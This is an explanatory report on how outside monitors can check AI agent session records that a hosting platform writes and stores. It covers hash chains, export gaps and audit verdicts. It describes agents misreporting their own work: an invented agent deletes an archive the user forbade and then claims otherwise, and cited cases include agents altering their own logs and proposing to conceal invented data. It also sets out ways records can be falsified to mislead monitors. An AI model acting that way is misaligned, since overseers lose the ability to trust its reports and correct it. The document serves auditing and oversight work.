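# Verifying AI agent session records when the hosting platform controls the logs

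## Who writes an AI agent's session record and how it reaches an outside monitor

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser or an email service. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model itself only produces output. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, passes it prompts, carries out the tool calls it requests and usually records what happened. The harness also determines what the model sees, where the system keeps its state and how results return to the model, according to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026).

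The session record, or transcript, stores the prompts, model output, tool calls and results of one agent run. Engineers read these records to find the step where a run failed, and investigators read them to reconstruct an incident. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim about a system.

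The hosting platform is the company that runs the agent and stores its session records. An external monitor is a person, organisation or program outside the platform that reads those records to judge what the agent did, such as a customer's compliance department, an auditor or a regulator. The monitor was not present during the run and often has only the record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness, the framework's own software, was the only writer in every one. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three kept a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, which the harness also wrote. Language models made this assessment by reading source code. A model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, but the human annotators' sample did not include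 this property.

### One tool call along the transcript path

An event passes through several stages, together called the transcript path, before a monitor reads a copy of it. *Retrieve session transcripts*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes a sample short enough to follow through all of them. In the sample, a user asks Cowork, an Anthropic agent running here in a desktop app on the user's machine, to fix a failing test. The model sends a request to read the test file, receives its contents and reports back.

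**Model output.** The vendor's servers run the model and write its output. The output contains a sentence ("I'll read the test file first.") and a structured block that names a tool (Read), gives a file path as its argument, and includes an identifier that will later link the call to its result. The vendor could alter this output before anyone else sees it, and so could any software that relays the traffic.

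The harness parses the block, extracts the tool name and argument, and runs or rejects the call. Whoever controls the harness can change the call before it runs or leave the reply out of the record.

**Tool execution.** The Read tool opens the file and returns its text. The tool and the operating system produce this output, and the machine's administrator could change it. If a tool contacts someone else's system, such as a mail server, that system's owner may keep a separate log of the event.

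The harness then appends the result to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model, so the vendor also receives the tool result, in whatever form the harness passes it on. The harness can also change earlier turns when it resends the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes such edits to messages, tools and system prompts, some of which are legitimate, and the restrictions on them for the company's newer models.

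Some harnesses keep their own copy of the session record. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves each transcript as plain text in a folder on the user's machine and, according to Anthropic, keeps it for 30 days by default. Anyone with write access to that folder can change an entry with a text editor. For business customers who have turned on the feature, Anthropic also records the conversation on its own servers as requests arrive, and it can change that copy.

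The **export interface** is the program through which readers request records. Anthropic's version reconstructs a transcript from the stored model calls for each request. It shortens long entries, replaces some entries with placeholders and adds its own marker messages, so an export can differ from the stored data even if nobody has altered that data.

The monitor could alter its copy of the record after downloading it, and may have to show that it did not. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* advises customers to store each export with its source, the query, the time and a hash (a fingerprint of the data) of every record. Anthropic's list endpoints, the addresses that return lists of records, provide no total count or checksum to confirm that a download is complete. Anthropic also warns that a monitor can permanently miss a session if it requests only sessions updated since the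 exact time of its previous request, because the system may still have been indexing that session's last call.

### Three arrangements

Where the agent runs determines how much of this path the platform controls. The table shows who controls each stage under three common arrangements.

| Stage | Agent on the user's machine, vendor's model | Agent hosted wholly by the platform | Agent run inside a laboratory |
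|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | Vendor | Platform, or a vendor it buys from | Laboratory |
| Harness | User's side, often with the vendor's code | Platform | Laboratory |
| Tool execution | User's side | Platform, until a tool reaches an outside system | Laboratory, often on its own internal systems |
| Storage | User's disk, and the vendor's servers where capture is on | Platform | Laboratory |
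| Export | Vendor's interface, or the local file itself | Platform | Laboratory |
| Monitor's copy | Monitor | Monitor | Monitor, if the laboratory lets a copy leave |

The vendor controls the least when the agent runs on the user's machine. The tools act on a computer that the vendor does not administer, so the customer can install its own logging of processes, files and network connections. The customer can also have the harness stream events to its own collector in a common telemetry format called OpenTelemetry, which both Anthropic and OpenAI support. The customer then controls where the events are stored, although the harness still writes them.

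This arrangement has a second weakness, which matters when the monitor doubts the customer. The vendor's record covers what the model received and returned. Anthropic states that its transcripts of local sessions do not show what happened on the device, and that it does not capture activity that never reaches its servers. A user who controls the harness can therefore feed false tool results into the vendor's record, but cannot edit what the vendor has already stored. Dai and colleagues tested that separation on 84 runs of three harnesses. They retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls and found each one byte-for-byte identical to the log they had kept outside the harness.

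When the platform hosts the whole agent, one company owns the harness, the tools' working environment, the store and the export interface. Anthropic's Cowork sessions that start on the web or a phone work this way, as do cloud tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *OpenAI Compliance Logs*, documentation from Speakeasy, a software vendor that imports these logs, notes that Codex cloud tasks emit no telemetry from a user's device, so OpenAI's feed is Speakeasy's only source for their token usage. The only evidence outside the platform is what crosses its boundary: the user's own prompts, and the traces that the agent leaves on other companies' systems, such as a delivered email or a change to code on a third party's server. Some cases are mixed, such as Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent that people start from the messaging service Slack and that can run on machines the customer hosts.

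A laboratory that runs its own agents internally is the model vendor, harness operator, customer and first reader of the logs. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such a deployment. Employees' Codex sessions run under a network policy that blocks some destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, and a second AI agent approves certain requests in place of a person. The sessions appear in the log platform of OpenAI's own corporate workspace, where another AI agent reads them when a security alert fires and passes its analysis to the security team. These logs may be detailed, and OpenAI has its own reasons to want them accurate. But OpenAI writes every entry described, including the approvals, and much of the work can take place on internal systems where no outsider keeps a log, so an outside monitor depends on the laboratory for both access to the records and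 their accuracy.

### What current export interfaces return

Anthropic's Compliance API is one of the more detailed current interfaces. The company has extended it from chats to Claude Code and Cowork sessions. A blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026), dates the endpoints for local sessions to 11 August 2026. One endpoint lists sessions, another returns a session's details, and a third returns its transcript. Only an owner of the customer's organisation can create the required key, so an auditor or regulator needs the customer's cooperation or exported files.

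The transcript contains user prompts, the model's text, tool calls and the text parts of tool results, with nothing masked. Anthropic leaves out the following:

- The model's raw reasoning, which Anthropic stores in "thinking blocks".
- The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. A marker takes its place.
- The definitions of the tools available to the agent.
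- Images, PDFs and other content that is not text.
- Anything beyond the first 10,000 bytes of a tool input or of a text entry in a tool result, unless the reader asks for more. The ceiling is about 1 MiB.

These omissions limit what a monitor can judge. Without the system prompt, for example, the monitor may be unable to tell whether the agent exceeded its instructions.

Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* lists the sessions that never appear in the interface: Claude Code sessions that authenticate with an API key, sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's own cloud, and sessions under an agreement that Anthropic retain no data. Capture begins only once the customer has enabled the interface. Anthropic stores captured local sessions for six years by default. Cloud sessions have no default retention period, and the interface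 no longer returns them once a user deletes them.

Each message in a local session has a provenance field that helps a monitor determine where the content came from. An empty field means that Anthropic captured the content itself. The value "client_asserted" marks an assistant message that the harness supplied as history and that Anthropic could not match to any response it had captured. The value "not_captured" is ambiguous because Anthropic uses it both when no content is available for a turn and when it holds the content but withholds it under its data-handling policies. A "not found" response to a session request is also ambiguous. It can mean that the session never existed, that the key does not cover that organisation, that a no-retention agreement applies or that every entry has expired.

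OpenAI offers a comparable export for Codex. OpenAI's *Governance* page lists prompt text, the agent's responses, identifiers for user, time and model, and token usage, but does not mention the model's reasoning. Elastic, whose software imports these logs, reports that they also include tool calls. The export excludes Codex use that authenticates with an API key. OpenAI retains the logs for up to 30 days, so a monitor investigating an older incident can use them only if the customer exported them in time. A December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) calls the exported files "immutable" but describes no way for a customer to test that.

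### Hashes, signatures and hash chains

Three standard techniques allow a reader to test whether someone has changed a record.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs with the same hash. A monitor who notes the hash of a transcript on Monday can use it on Friday to check whether a file is the same transcript, but not whether the transcript was accurate on Monday.

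A digital signature ties data to the holder of a private key. The holder computes the signature from the data and the key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the data. If a platform signs its exports, an export altered in transit will fail this check, and the platform will find it hard to deny that it issued the original. But the platform can still sign an altered version just as easily.

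A hash chain links the entries of a log. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so that for entry number *i* with content *eᵢ*, the hash is *hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*), where H is the hash function. Here is the tool call from Anthropic's sample as a chain, with invented four-character hashes:

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User: fix the failing test | none | 7a1c |
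| 2 | Model: read tests/auth_test.py | 7a1c | e30b |
| 3 | Tool result: contents of the file | e30b | 95d2 |

Suppose someone later changes the file name in entry 2. The entry's hash becomes, say, 4f88, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, e30b, and the mismatch reveals the edit. A person who can rewrite the whole log can make the chain consistent again by putting 4f88 into entry 3 and computing a new final hash, c61e. Only a reader who had kept the old final hash, 95d2, would notice, so outsiders keep copies of final hashes, known as checkpoints. The same reader would notice if entry 3 had been deleted, which the log alone would not reveal because the two remaining entries still form a valid chain.

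### Integrity and completeness

All three techniques protect integrity, which means that entries have not changed since they were recorded. Completeness is a separate property, which requires the record to contain every relevant event. *Auditable Agents* (2026) likewise lists the integrity of a record and the recoverability of the agent's actions separately among its five conditions for an audit.

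Zhao illustrates the difference with a hypothetical case. A firm's agent sends documents by email, and its log is signed and hash-chained. An auditor verifies the log and finds no fault. The log lists three external emails with attachments for the month, but the firm's mail gateway, which all outgoing email must pass through, recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Verifying the log again would not show which of these happened.

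Zhao also gives a short proof that better cryptography would not help. The proof compares two months. In the first, every email had the required approval. The second is identical except that the agent sent one more email without approval and did not log it. The signed log and any checkpoint of it are the same for both months, so a rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both. If that verdict is "every email had approval", it is wrong for the second month. The proof assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of the log but never invents them.

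Real harnesses can both omit events from a record and invent them. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by the coding harness aider, then made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, because an entry that was false from the start can still have perfect integrity. Auditors use a separate term, occurrence, for the property that the recorded events took place, which the invented sentences violate.

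Anthropic's sample transcript has a gap of this kind. It ends with the model's statement that it has updated the test, but the only tool call in the transcript reads a file. The documentation presumably abbreviates the session. In a real record, the gap could mean that the agent claimed work it never did, or that it made the edit and the entry is missing. A signature over the five messages could be valid in either case.

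## How a session record can come to be false or incomplete

A missing tool call, as in Anthropic's sample, is only one way a session record can misrepresent a run. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, tests a log against an adversary who can change, delete, insert or reorder entries, or cut off the end. Dai and colleagues sort faults in agent records into omissions, rewrites and fabrications. Both lists cover faults within a single log. A platform that stores many sessions and serves many readers can also leave out a whole session, supply the record of a different one, give two readers different versions, or export a summary in place of the original.

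The table lists these forms by their effect on the record. "Platform" means the company acting as a company, "employee" means someone on its staff acting without its authority, and "fault" means loss or error that nobody intended. An independent record covers the same events but is written by a party the platform does not control.

| Form | Effect on the record | Stage where it can happen | Who or what could cause it | Evidence that would expose it |
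|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration | An entry differs from the event it describes | Tool execution, harness, storage, export | Platform, employee, intruder, agent, fault | An earlier copy or hash; an independent record if the entry was false from the start |
| Omission of events | Entries are missing from a session | Harness, storage, export | Platform, employee, intruder, agent, fault | An independent record of the missing event |
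| Omission of whole sessions | A session does not appear at all | Harness, storage, export | Platform, employee, intruder, agent, fault | A session that the monitor started or that left traces on outside systems |
| Insertion | An entry describes an event that never happened | Harness, storage, export | Platform, employee, intruder, agent, fault | A complete independent record that lacks the event |
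| Truncation | The record stops before the session did | Harness, storage, export | Platform, employee, intruder, agent, fault | A final hash or entry count held outside; later effects on outside systems |
| Reordering | The entries are genuine but their sequence is wrong | Harness, storage, export | Platform, employee, intruder, agent, fault | An earlier checkpoint; times in an independent record |
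| Substitution of another model's output | The record attributes text to a model that did not produce it | Model output, harness | Platform or its model vendor, employee, intruder, fault | The vendor's own copy of the call; proof of which model ran |
| Substitution of another session's output | Genuine entries come from the wrong run | Harness, storage, export | Platform, employee, intruder, agent, fault | Prompts, times or outside effects known from the right run |
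| Equivocation | Different readers receive different versions | Export | Platform, employee, intruder | A comparison of the readers' copies or hashes |
| Summary in place of the original | Detail disappears and the wording is new | Harness, export | Platform, employee, intruder, agent | The original entries, or a hash of them |

The agent belongs in the fourth column only if it can write to the record or act outside the logged path. When the agent runs on a customer's machine, the customer's staff control the harness and could cause most of the same faults.

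The evidence that can expose a false record depends on the stage at which the falsehood entered. A hash taken earlier exposes a change made in storage, but not an entry that was already false when the harness wrote it. The falsehood can also begin before the harness writes anything. In an experiment by Dai and colleagues, failing test results reached both the model and the record as passes, and a separate log of the model's traffic contained the same false line. The researchers had also logged the test program's exit code, a number that a program returns to report success or failure, at the operating-system level. The exit code contradicted the false line in all 11 runs that had a failing result.

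A hash chain whose latest entries have been deleted still verifies if the reader has no checkpoint, and a checkpoint protects only the entries before it. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proposes an authenticated log for agents, but its guarantee excludes entries added after the latest checkpoint. In that design, the entries from one pass through the agent's loop are exposed, but a platform that publishes a checkpoint once a day would leave up to a day's entries exposed.

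Substitution can also use genuine material. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes replay, in which an adversary presents old but valid log messages as though they recorded new events. An adversary can likewise present the whole record of a different session, in which every signature may be valid. A reader who holds anything from the right run has a good chance of noticing. When Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered records with the outside log of the wrong run, their check flagged all 199. Another model's output is harder to recognise, because a cheaper model may produce ordinary text. To expose it, the monitor needs the vendor's copy, a processor's signed statement about the software it ran, or a repeat of the computation.

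A platform that equivocates shows different readers different versions of the log, and each version can pass every check on its own. Readers have to compare what they received to detect this. *Accountability of Things* (2023), a paper on logging for smart devices, describes a scheme in which readers immediately share the receipts they get for log entries.

Summaries are often legitimate. Anthropic's export, for example, openly shortens long entries. But a monitor may mistake a summary for the full record and treat the absence of an event as evidence that it did not happen.

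### One session in four versions

In the invented eight-event session below, a firm's agent has to tidy a shared folder. The first column of text gives the true record, and each of the other three shows what a reader would receive after one change.

| Event | True record | Event 5 altered | Event 7 omitted | End cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User: delete the old test files, and ask me before deleting anything else | Same | Same | Same |
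| 2 | Agent lists the folder | Same | Same | Same |
| 3 | Tool result: 40 test files and an archive of client contracts | Same | Same | Same |
| 4 | Agent asks whether it may also delete the archive | Same | Same | Same |
| 5 | User: no | **User: yes** | Same | Same |
| 6 | Agent deletes the 40 test files | Same | Same | Same |
| 7 | Agent deletes the archive | Same | **No entry** | **No entry** |
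| 8 | Agent: I deleted the 40 test files and nothing else | Same | Same | **No entry** |

A reader of the true record would correctly conclude that the agent deleted the archive after the user refused permission, then gave a false account of what it had done.

With event 5 altered, the reader would wrongly conclude that the user authorised the deletion. The agent's last message would still contradict event 7, but the contradiction would look like careless reporting by an agent that had stayed within its instructions.

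The version without event 7 is the most misleading. Nothing in its seven remaining entries looks out of place, so a reader would conclude that the agent asked, accepted the refusal, did the job and reported it accurately.

If the end of the record were cut off, the reader would conclude that the agent had obeyed the user and that the session had stopped before the agent could report. If the firm later noticed that the archive was missing, it might suspect an employee with access to the folder.

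The user's copy of the conversation would expose the altered answer. The file server's log, if the platform does not control it, would show the deletion that is missing from the other two versions. An outsider who had recorded the hash of all eight entries could expose any of the three changes, but only if it was made after the hash was recorded.

The agent's statement in event 8 is false even in the true record. A monitor can rely on the record only as evidence that the agent wrote those words. The same caution applies to any summary an agent writes of its own work. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from OpenAI's training runs in which an agent, in its task summary, proposed inventing missing historical data and concealing this from the user.

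Careful reading catches some changes of this kind but misses many. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 records once and gave the altered and original versions to AI and human readers in separate sessions. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals, so its flags were much weaker evidence of alteration. A majority of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The human readers caught 19 of the 41 fabrications, 16 of the 46 omissions and 7 of the 28 rewrites.

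The researchers had repaired their method for making these changes until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick out the altered one. Clumsier changes would presumably be easier to spot. But in a separate test, with replies that the harness had never recorded, one model called 7 of 14 incomplete records unfaithful and said the same of 5 of 13 honest ones, a difference too small to be useful.

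### The company, an employee, an intruder or the agent

**The company** has the most control over the records. Where it hosts the whole agent, it can change a record at every stage and make its other records match. It may also have a motive, because the record can be evidence in a claim against it. Hua and colleagues point out that a user who seeks compensation may have to get the evidence from the party facing the claim. They propose an insurance scheme that trusts the agent's provider to install the recording software correctly, but not to preserve or hand over the records honestly. They also allow for dishonest users, who might file invalid claims or provoke a violation to collect the payment. A monitor should therefore not assume that the person who complains about a record is honest.

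**An employee** can use only the access that comes with the job, unless the company's controls are weak. The employee may be hiding a personal mistake, and the company may be as much a victim as the customer. Access logs and colleagues' statements can help show that one administrator edited a record, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the company ordered the edit, because the company controls them too.

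**An intruder** usually wants to hide the intrusion. Much of the research on secure logging addresses this threat, and one of its main techniques is forward integrity. The logging system authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces that key with a new one, computed so that nobody can work backwards from the new key to the old. An intruder who steals Friday's key cannot use it to forge Thursday's entries. But a platform that holds the first key can compute all the later ones and rewrite the whole log, so forward integrity gives a monitor little protection against the platform. It also doesn't reveal that the final entries have been removed unless the log carries an additional check, as *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) explains.

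Agents that run on a user's machine give intruders another way in. Pirch and colleagues studied open-source agents that can install third-party add-ons called skills, and they cite the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which found hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. In all four agents they tested, the code that controls file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text. A log that the same process can access may be no better protected.

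An agent can change a session record if it has write access to it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that agents altered parts of their own records in over 7% of the transcripts it examined from one incident at OpenAI. This can happen without the platform's knowledge or approval, but the platform is still responsible for the permissions that made it possible. A monitor should ask whether the agent could write to its own log.

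The four causes can overlap. An intruder may use an employee's account or give an agent instructions that lead it to change a file. The name on an edit shows which account made it, but not necessarily who was responsible.

### Loss without intent

Records also lose content by accident. A computer often holds new log entries in a temporary cache before writing them to disk. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* notes that a crash can destroy the cached entries and leave older ones inconsistent. The newest entries are most at risk, and investigators often need them because they describe what happened just before the failure.

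Some losses come from the harness's design. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection in its record. When Dai and colleagues ran the unmodified release with GPT-5.5, rejected replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, they found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. Smaller gaps occurred because the coding harness aider kept some conversation summaries only in memory, and because two harnesses lost a few messages when a run reached its time limit.

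Resets and retention limits also remove data from session records. METR found small gaps in most of the OpenAI transcripts, partly because the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents worked, were reset. It did not know why so many agents' activity cut off early on 12 July. Retention limits, such as OpenAI's 30 days, can empty a record even when everyone involved follows the rules.

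A monitor often cannot tell whether missing entries were lost in a crash or deleted. If a crash destroys the last two of the folder session's eight entries on one platform, and an employee deletes the same two on another, the six surviving entries are identical, so no test of them can distinguish the two cases. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* credits Blass and Noubir with showing that every secure logging system then in existence was vulnerable for this reason, because an attacker could pass off a deletion as the result of a crash.

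If only the damaging entries are missing from a record, a random failure seems less likely, but the gap doesn't prove intent. SWE-agent's records were missing exactly those replies that broke its rules on tool calls, although nobody had decided to hide them.

Other evidence can make one explanation for a gap more plausible. The monitor can ask when the platform first reported the gap, whether unrelated sessions lost entries at the same moment, and whether a crash report exists from that time. But the platform usually writes these records too, so a gap that several customers noticed independently before the dispute began would be better evidence of an ordinary fault.

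Zhao's hypothetical firm requires approval for its agent's emails. A storage migration has destroyed an hour of the approval log, and one email from that hour has no approval on record. The auditor cannot tell whether the email broke the policy, because its approval may have been in the lost hour. The correct verdict on the email is "undecidable", and the lost log is a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping.

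Under Hua and colleagues' insurance scheme, by contrast, a provider has three days to produce the record after a user files a claim. If the record is unavailable or does not match the hashes committed earlier, the user receives the payment as though a violation had occurred. This gives providers a strong reason to keep good backups, but it would sometimes penalise an honest provider for a crash. Both approaches are defensible, because Zhao's verdict describes what the evidence shows, while the insurance rule determines who pays when the evidence is missing. A monitor can apply the insurance rule only if the platform agreed to it in advance, and the payment does not prove that the agent did anything wrong.

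### Documented cases and open possibilities

A limited news search in autumn 2026 found no confirmed case of a platform company falsifying an agent's session records. The search did not cover court disputes over chat logs, or cases in which an employee or intruder changed the records, so such cases may exist. Finding no confirmed case is weak evidence that companies do not falsify records, because few outsiders hold a second record that could expose a false one, and a successful falsification might never become news.

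The evidence for these forms is uneven. Omissions caused by faults and small alterations by agents are well documented. Dai and colleagues demonstrated deliberate omission and insertion by a harness, but only in their own experiments. The search turned up no incident of equivocation or of a platform substituting one session's record for another's. The reason to guard against these two is that the platform controls storage and export.

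The closest documented case at a large company involves Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that reads a customer's files to answer questions. Microsoft runs the assistant and writes the audit log that should show which files it read. In 2025 some of that file information was missing. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Redmond, 2025) says that Microsoft corrected the problem after someone reported it to the company's security team. Heise's *AI assistant* describes a defect that left entries out of the log, although its headline says that Copilot "falsified" access logs for months. The article also says that Microsoft knew about the defect for months and told neither the affected customers nor the public. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, notes that no direct harm had been reported. The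 case is evidence of omission and late disclosure, not deliberate falsification, but for customers who relied on the log during those months, the missing entries had the same effect as deliberate removal.

More recently, the chief executive of Keeper, a matchmaking company, alleged that Anthropic's Claude had added a rule to the company's code that disregarded users' stated skin-tone preferences. According to Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code*, Claude recorded the restriction internally but left the reference to skin tone out of a condensed update for Keeper's leadership. An Anthropic employee denied sabotage and said that some of the reports resembled "overcaution", in which the model sticks too rigidly to rules it has set for itself. The accusation remains unverified, and it concerns the agent's own summary, not a record that Anthropic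 changed. The reported timeline came partly from an engineer's session logs, which managers who read only the condensed update would not have seen.

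## Deciding which claims a record can settle

Before reading a session record, a monitor needs a claim that records could confirm or refute. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when someone has specified four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records needed and who writes each of them, and the rule for reaching a verdict from those records. The monitor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" fails this test, and so does the more specific claim "A person approves every external email", because it includes no policy version, period, record or writer.

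The method comes from professional assurance work. Under the international standard ISAE 3000, a practitioner checks whether the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence is obtainable before accepting an engagement. Fixing the decision rule early also stops the monitor or the platform from choosing a convenient rule after seeing the records.

In Zhao's hypothetical firm, an agent sends documents by email. Three systems write relevant records: the agent, an authorisation server that issues permissions called grants, and the mail gateway. A gateway is a component that an agent's actions must pass through and that keeps its own log of them. The worksheet below, condensed from Zhao's, turns the firm's statement into a claim that a monitor can check.

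| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | A person approves every external email |
| Policy | P-7, version 3: a grant must cover each external email with an attachment, naming the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved that grant before sending |
| Actions and period | External emails with attachments that the agent sent from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | Agent log (the agent), grant log (the authorisation server), delivery log (the mail gateway) |
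| Decision rule | One violating email contradicts the claim; support requires proof that every email is accounted for and complied |
| Out of reach | What the approving person understood or intended; who is legally responsible |

The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, and it would still hold if a person approved several documents for one recipient at once. A monitor should not report a verdict on the rewritten claim as a verdict on the firm's statement.

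The claim that every email in scope complied with the policy is contradicted if the records establish that at least one violated it. The claim is supported if the records establish that the monitor has seen every email in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the monitor names the missing record. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing grant, the records can establish it only if the log that should contain the grant is complete for the relevant period.

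An undecidable verdict may be temporary. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) treats each fact in an incomplete log as true, false or unknown, checks what it can, and keeps the remaining conditions as a "residual policy" to check when more entries arrive. The verdict will be permanent if the record has no place for the necessary information. *Auditable Agents* proves that a policy is undecidable, however many entries there are, if every relevant entry lacks a field that the policy needs. A monitor can often learn this from the export's documentation, as with the system prompt that Anthropic leaves out.

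The worksheet should also state how much each record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose entries for whether the capture finished, which population it came from, and what it excluded and why. They cite a verification company that excluded 82 of 3,413 public addresses from its data because it might have read only part of their content. In 74 of the 82, the reading had stopped exactly at the company's size limit. A hash of a partial reading is correct, but it is evidence only about the content before the cutoff.

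### The email case

Zhao follows the March claim through five states of evidence.

In **State A**, the monitor has only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do but not what it did in March, so the claim is undecidable. The monitor can still report that the permission is broader than the task required, since the task involved only one outside law firm.

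In **State B**, all three records agree about one email, tx-19. The authorisation server logged at 10:02:11 that a user had approved a grant for this recipient and this attachment. The agent's entry refers to that grant. The gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15 and computed the same attachment hash. This email complied with P-7, but supporting the March claim would require a similar match for every other delivery.

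**State C** is an email to a press address, tx-23. The agent's entry contains a user's confirmation from its chat window but no reference to a grant. The gateway logged the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant that covers it. The email therefore violated P-7, which is enough to contradict the claim for the whole month. The user may well have intended to send the email, but P-7 requires a grant, and the confirmation shows only that the agent's own interface registered an event under the user's account. If the server's log had a gap in that period, the verdict would be undecidable.

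**State D** is tx-31, the undecidable email from the hour whose records the storage migration erased. The agent's entry does not help because it lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records.

In **State E**, the signed log verifies but lacks the fourth email in the gateway's log. The server holds no grant for that email, so the email would be another violation if the agent sent it. But people can also use the agent's account, so the gateway's entry does not establish that the agent was the sender. The verdict is undecidable until another record identifies the sender, such as a gateway entry naming the program that sent each message.

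### Why the audited party's records cannot support the claim

Zhao proves the limits of such verdicts in a simple model. The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out actions, but it never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as the gateway, are outside its control and accurately record whatever passes through them. A "world" is one possible history of the month, including the records it produced. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only in worlds where the claim is true and "contradicted" only in worlds where it is false.

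**Lemma 1: same records, two possible worlds.** Suppose the claim is true in one world and false in another, but the rule is given the same records in both. A sound rule must then return "undecidable", because any other verdict would be wrong in one of the two worlds. This generalizes the earlier proof about two months with identical logs.

**Proposition 1 (one exception suffices).** Suppose the records show an email in scope, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it. In every world with these records, the email was sent, because nobody in the model invents actions, and it had no grant, because a complete log would contain one. The claim is therefore false in all of these worlds, whatever happened to the other emails.

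**Corollary 1 (no support without coverage).** Suppose the agent could always have taken one more violating action without changing any independent record that the rule reads. This is true when the rule reads only the audited party's records, or when the agent can send email by a route that avoids the gateway. A sound rule can then never return "supported". If the claim is false, that verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, adding one unapproved, unlogged email gives a second world with the same records in which the claim is false, so Lemma 1 applies.

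**Corollary 3.** Signatures do not help because the signed log and any checkpoint of it are identical in both worlds, as in the two-month proof. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes similar limits: a hash does not make content true, a signature does not show authorisation, and an external anchor does not show that the log captured everything.

Corollary 2 applies the same argument to approvals. If only the audited party recorded an approval, the same entry could exist without any person having given one, so the rule cannot return "supported".

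These results give only necessary conditions for a record to support a claim. Zhao has not tested the method on real records. The proposed test would involve planting known violations in complete records, deleting fields or whole logs, re-signing what remained, and counting how often auditors reached the correct verdict.

### Proving a violation and proving its absence

Supporting a claim that every email had a grant takes much more evidence than refuting it. Suppose the gateway logged 200 emails in March. If the grant log is complete, a monitor can refute the claim by finding one email without a grant. To support the claim, the monitor must match all 200 emails to grants and also show that no others were sent outside the gateway.

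A platform's own record is therefore more useful for finding violations than for ruling them out. A clean record may still be some evidence of good conduct, especially if the platform has signed it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a signature commits a participant to the record's accuracy but does not prove that an action happened. That commitment gives a company a reason to be careful, but it is not enough to make a claim "supported" in Zhao's sense.

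Zhao applies the method to six common claims. Five of them concern records of an agent's conduct:

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Run records that identify the model, tool definitions and controls, matched to the versions in force | Whether documentation of the model covers the system's controls |
| Every external action is in the log | A two-way comparison with an independent record that every such action must reach | An action that avoided every recorded path |
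| A person approves every external transmission | A grant from a separate server, covering the exact content and recipient and valid at the time | What the person understood |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy text in force, a tested log of actions and independent records of approval | Rules that depend on meaning, such as "disclose nothing identifying" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | For integrity, keys and a checkpoint that another party holds; for completeness, a record the agent does not write | Proof that nobody could tamper; events that no second record covers |

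### When the platform can also invent entries

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is optimistic. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi et al. in which some respondents described colleagues falsifying their organisations' accountability records.

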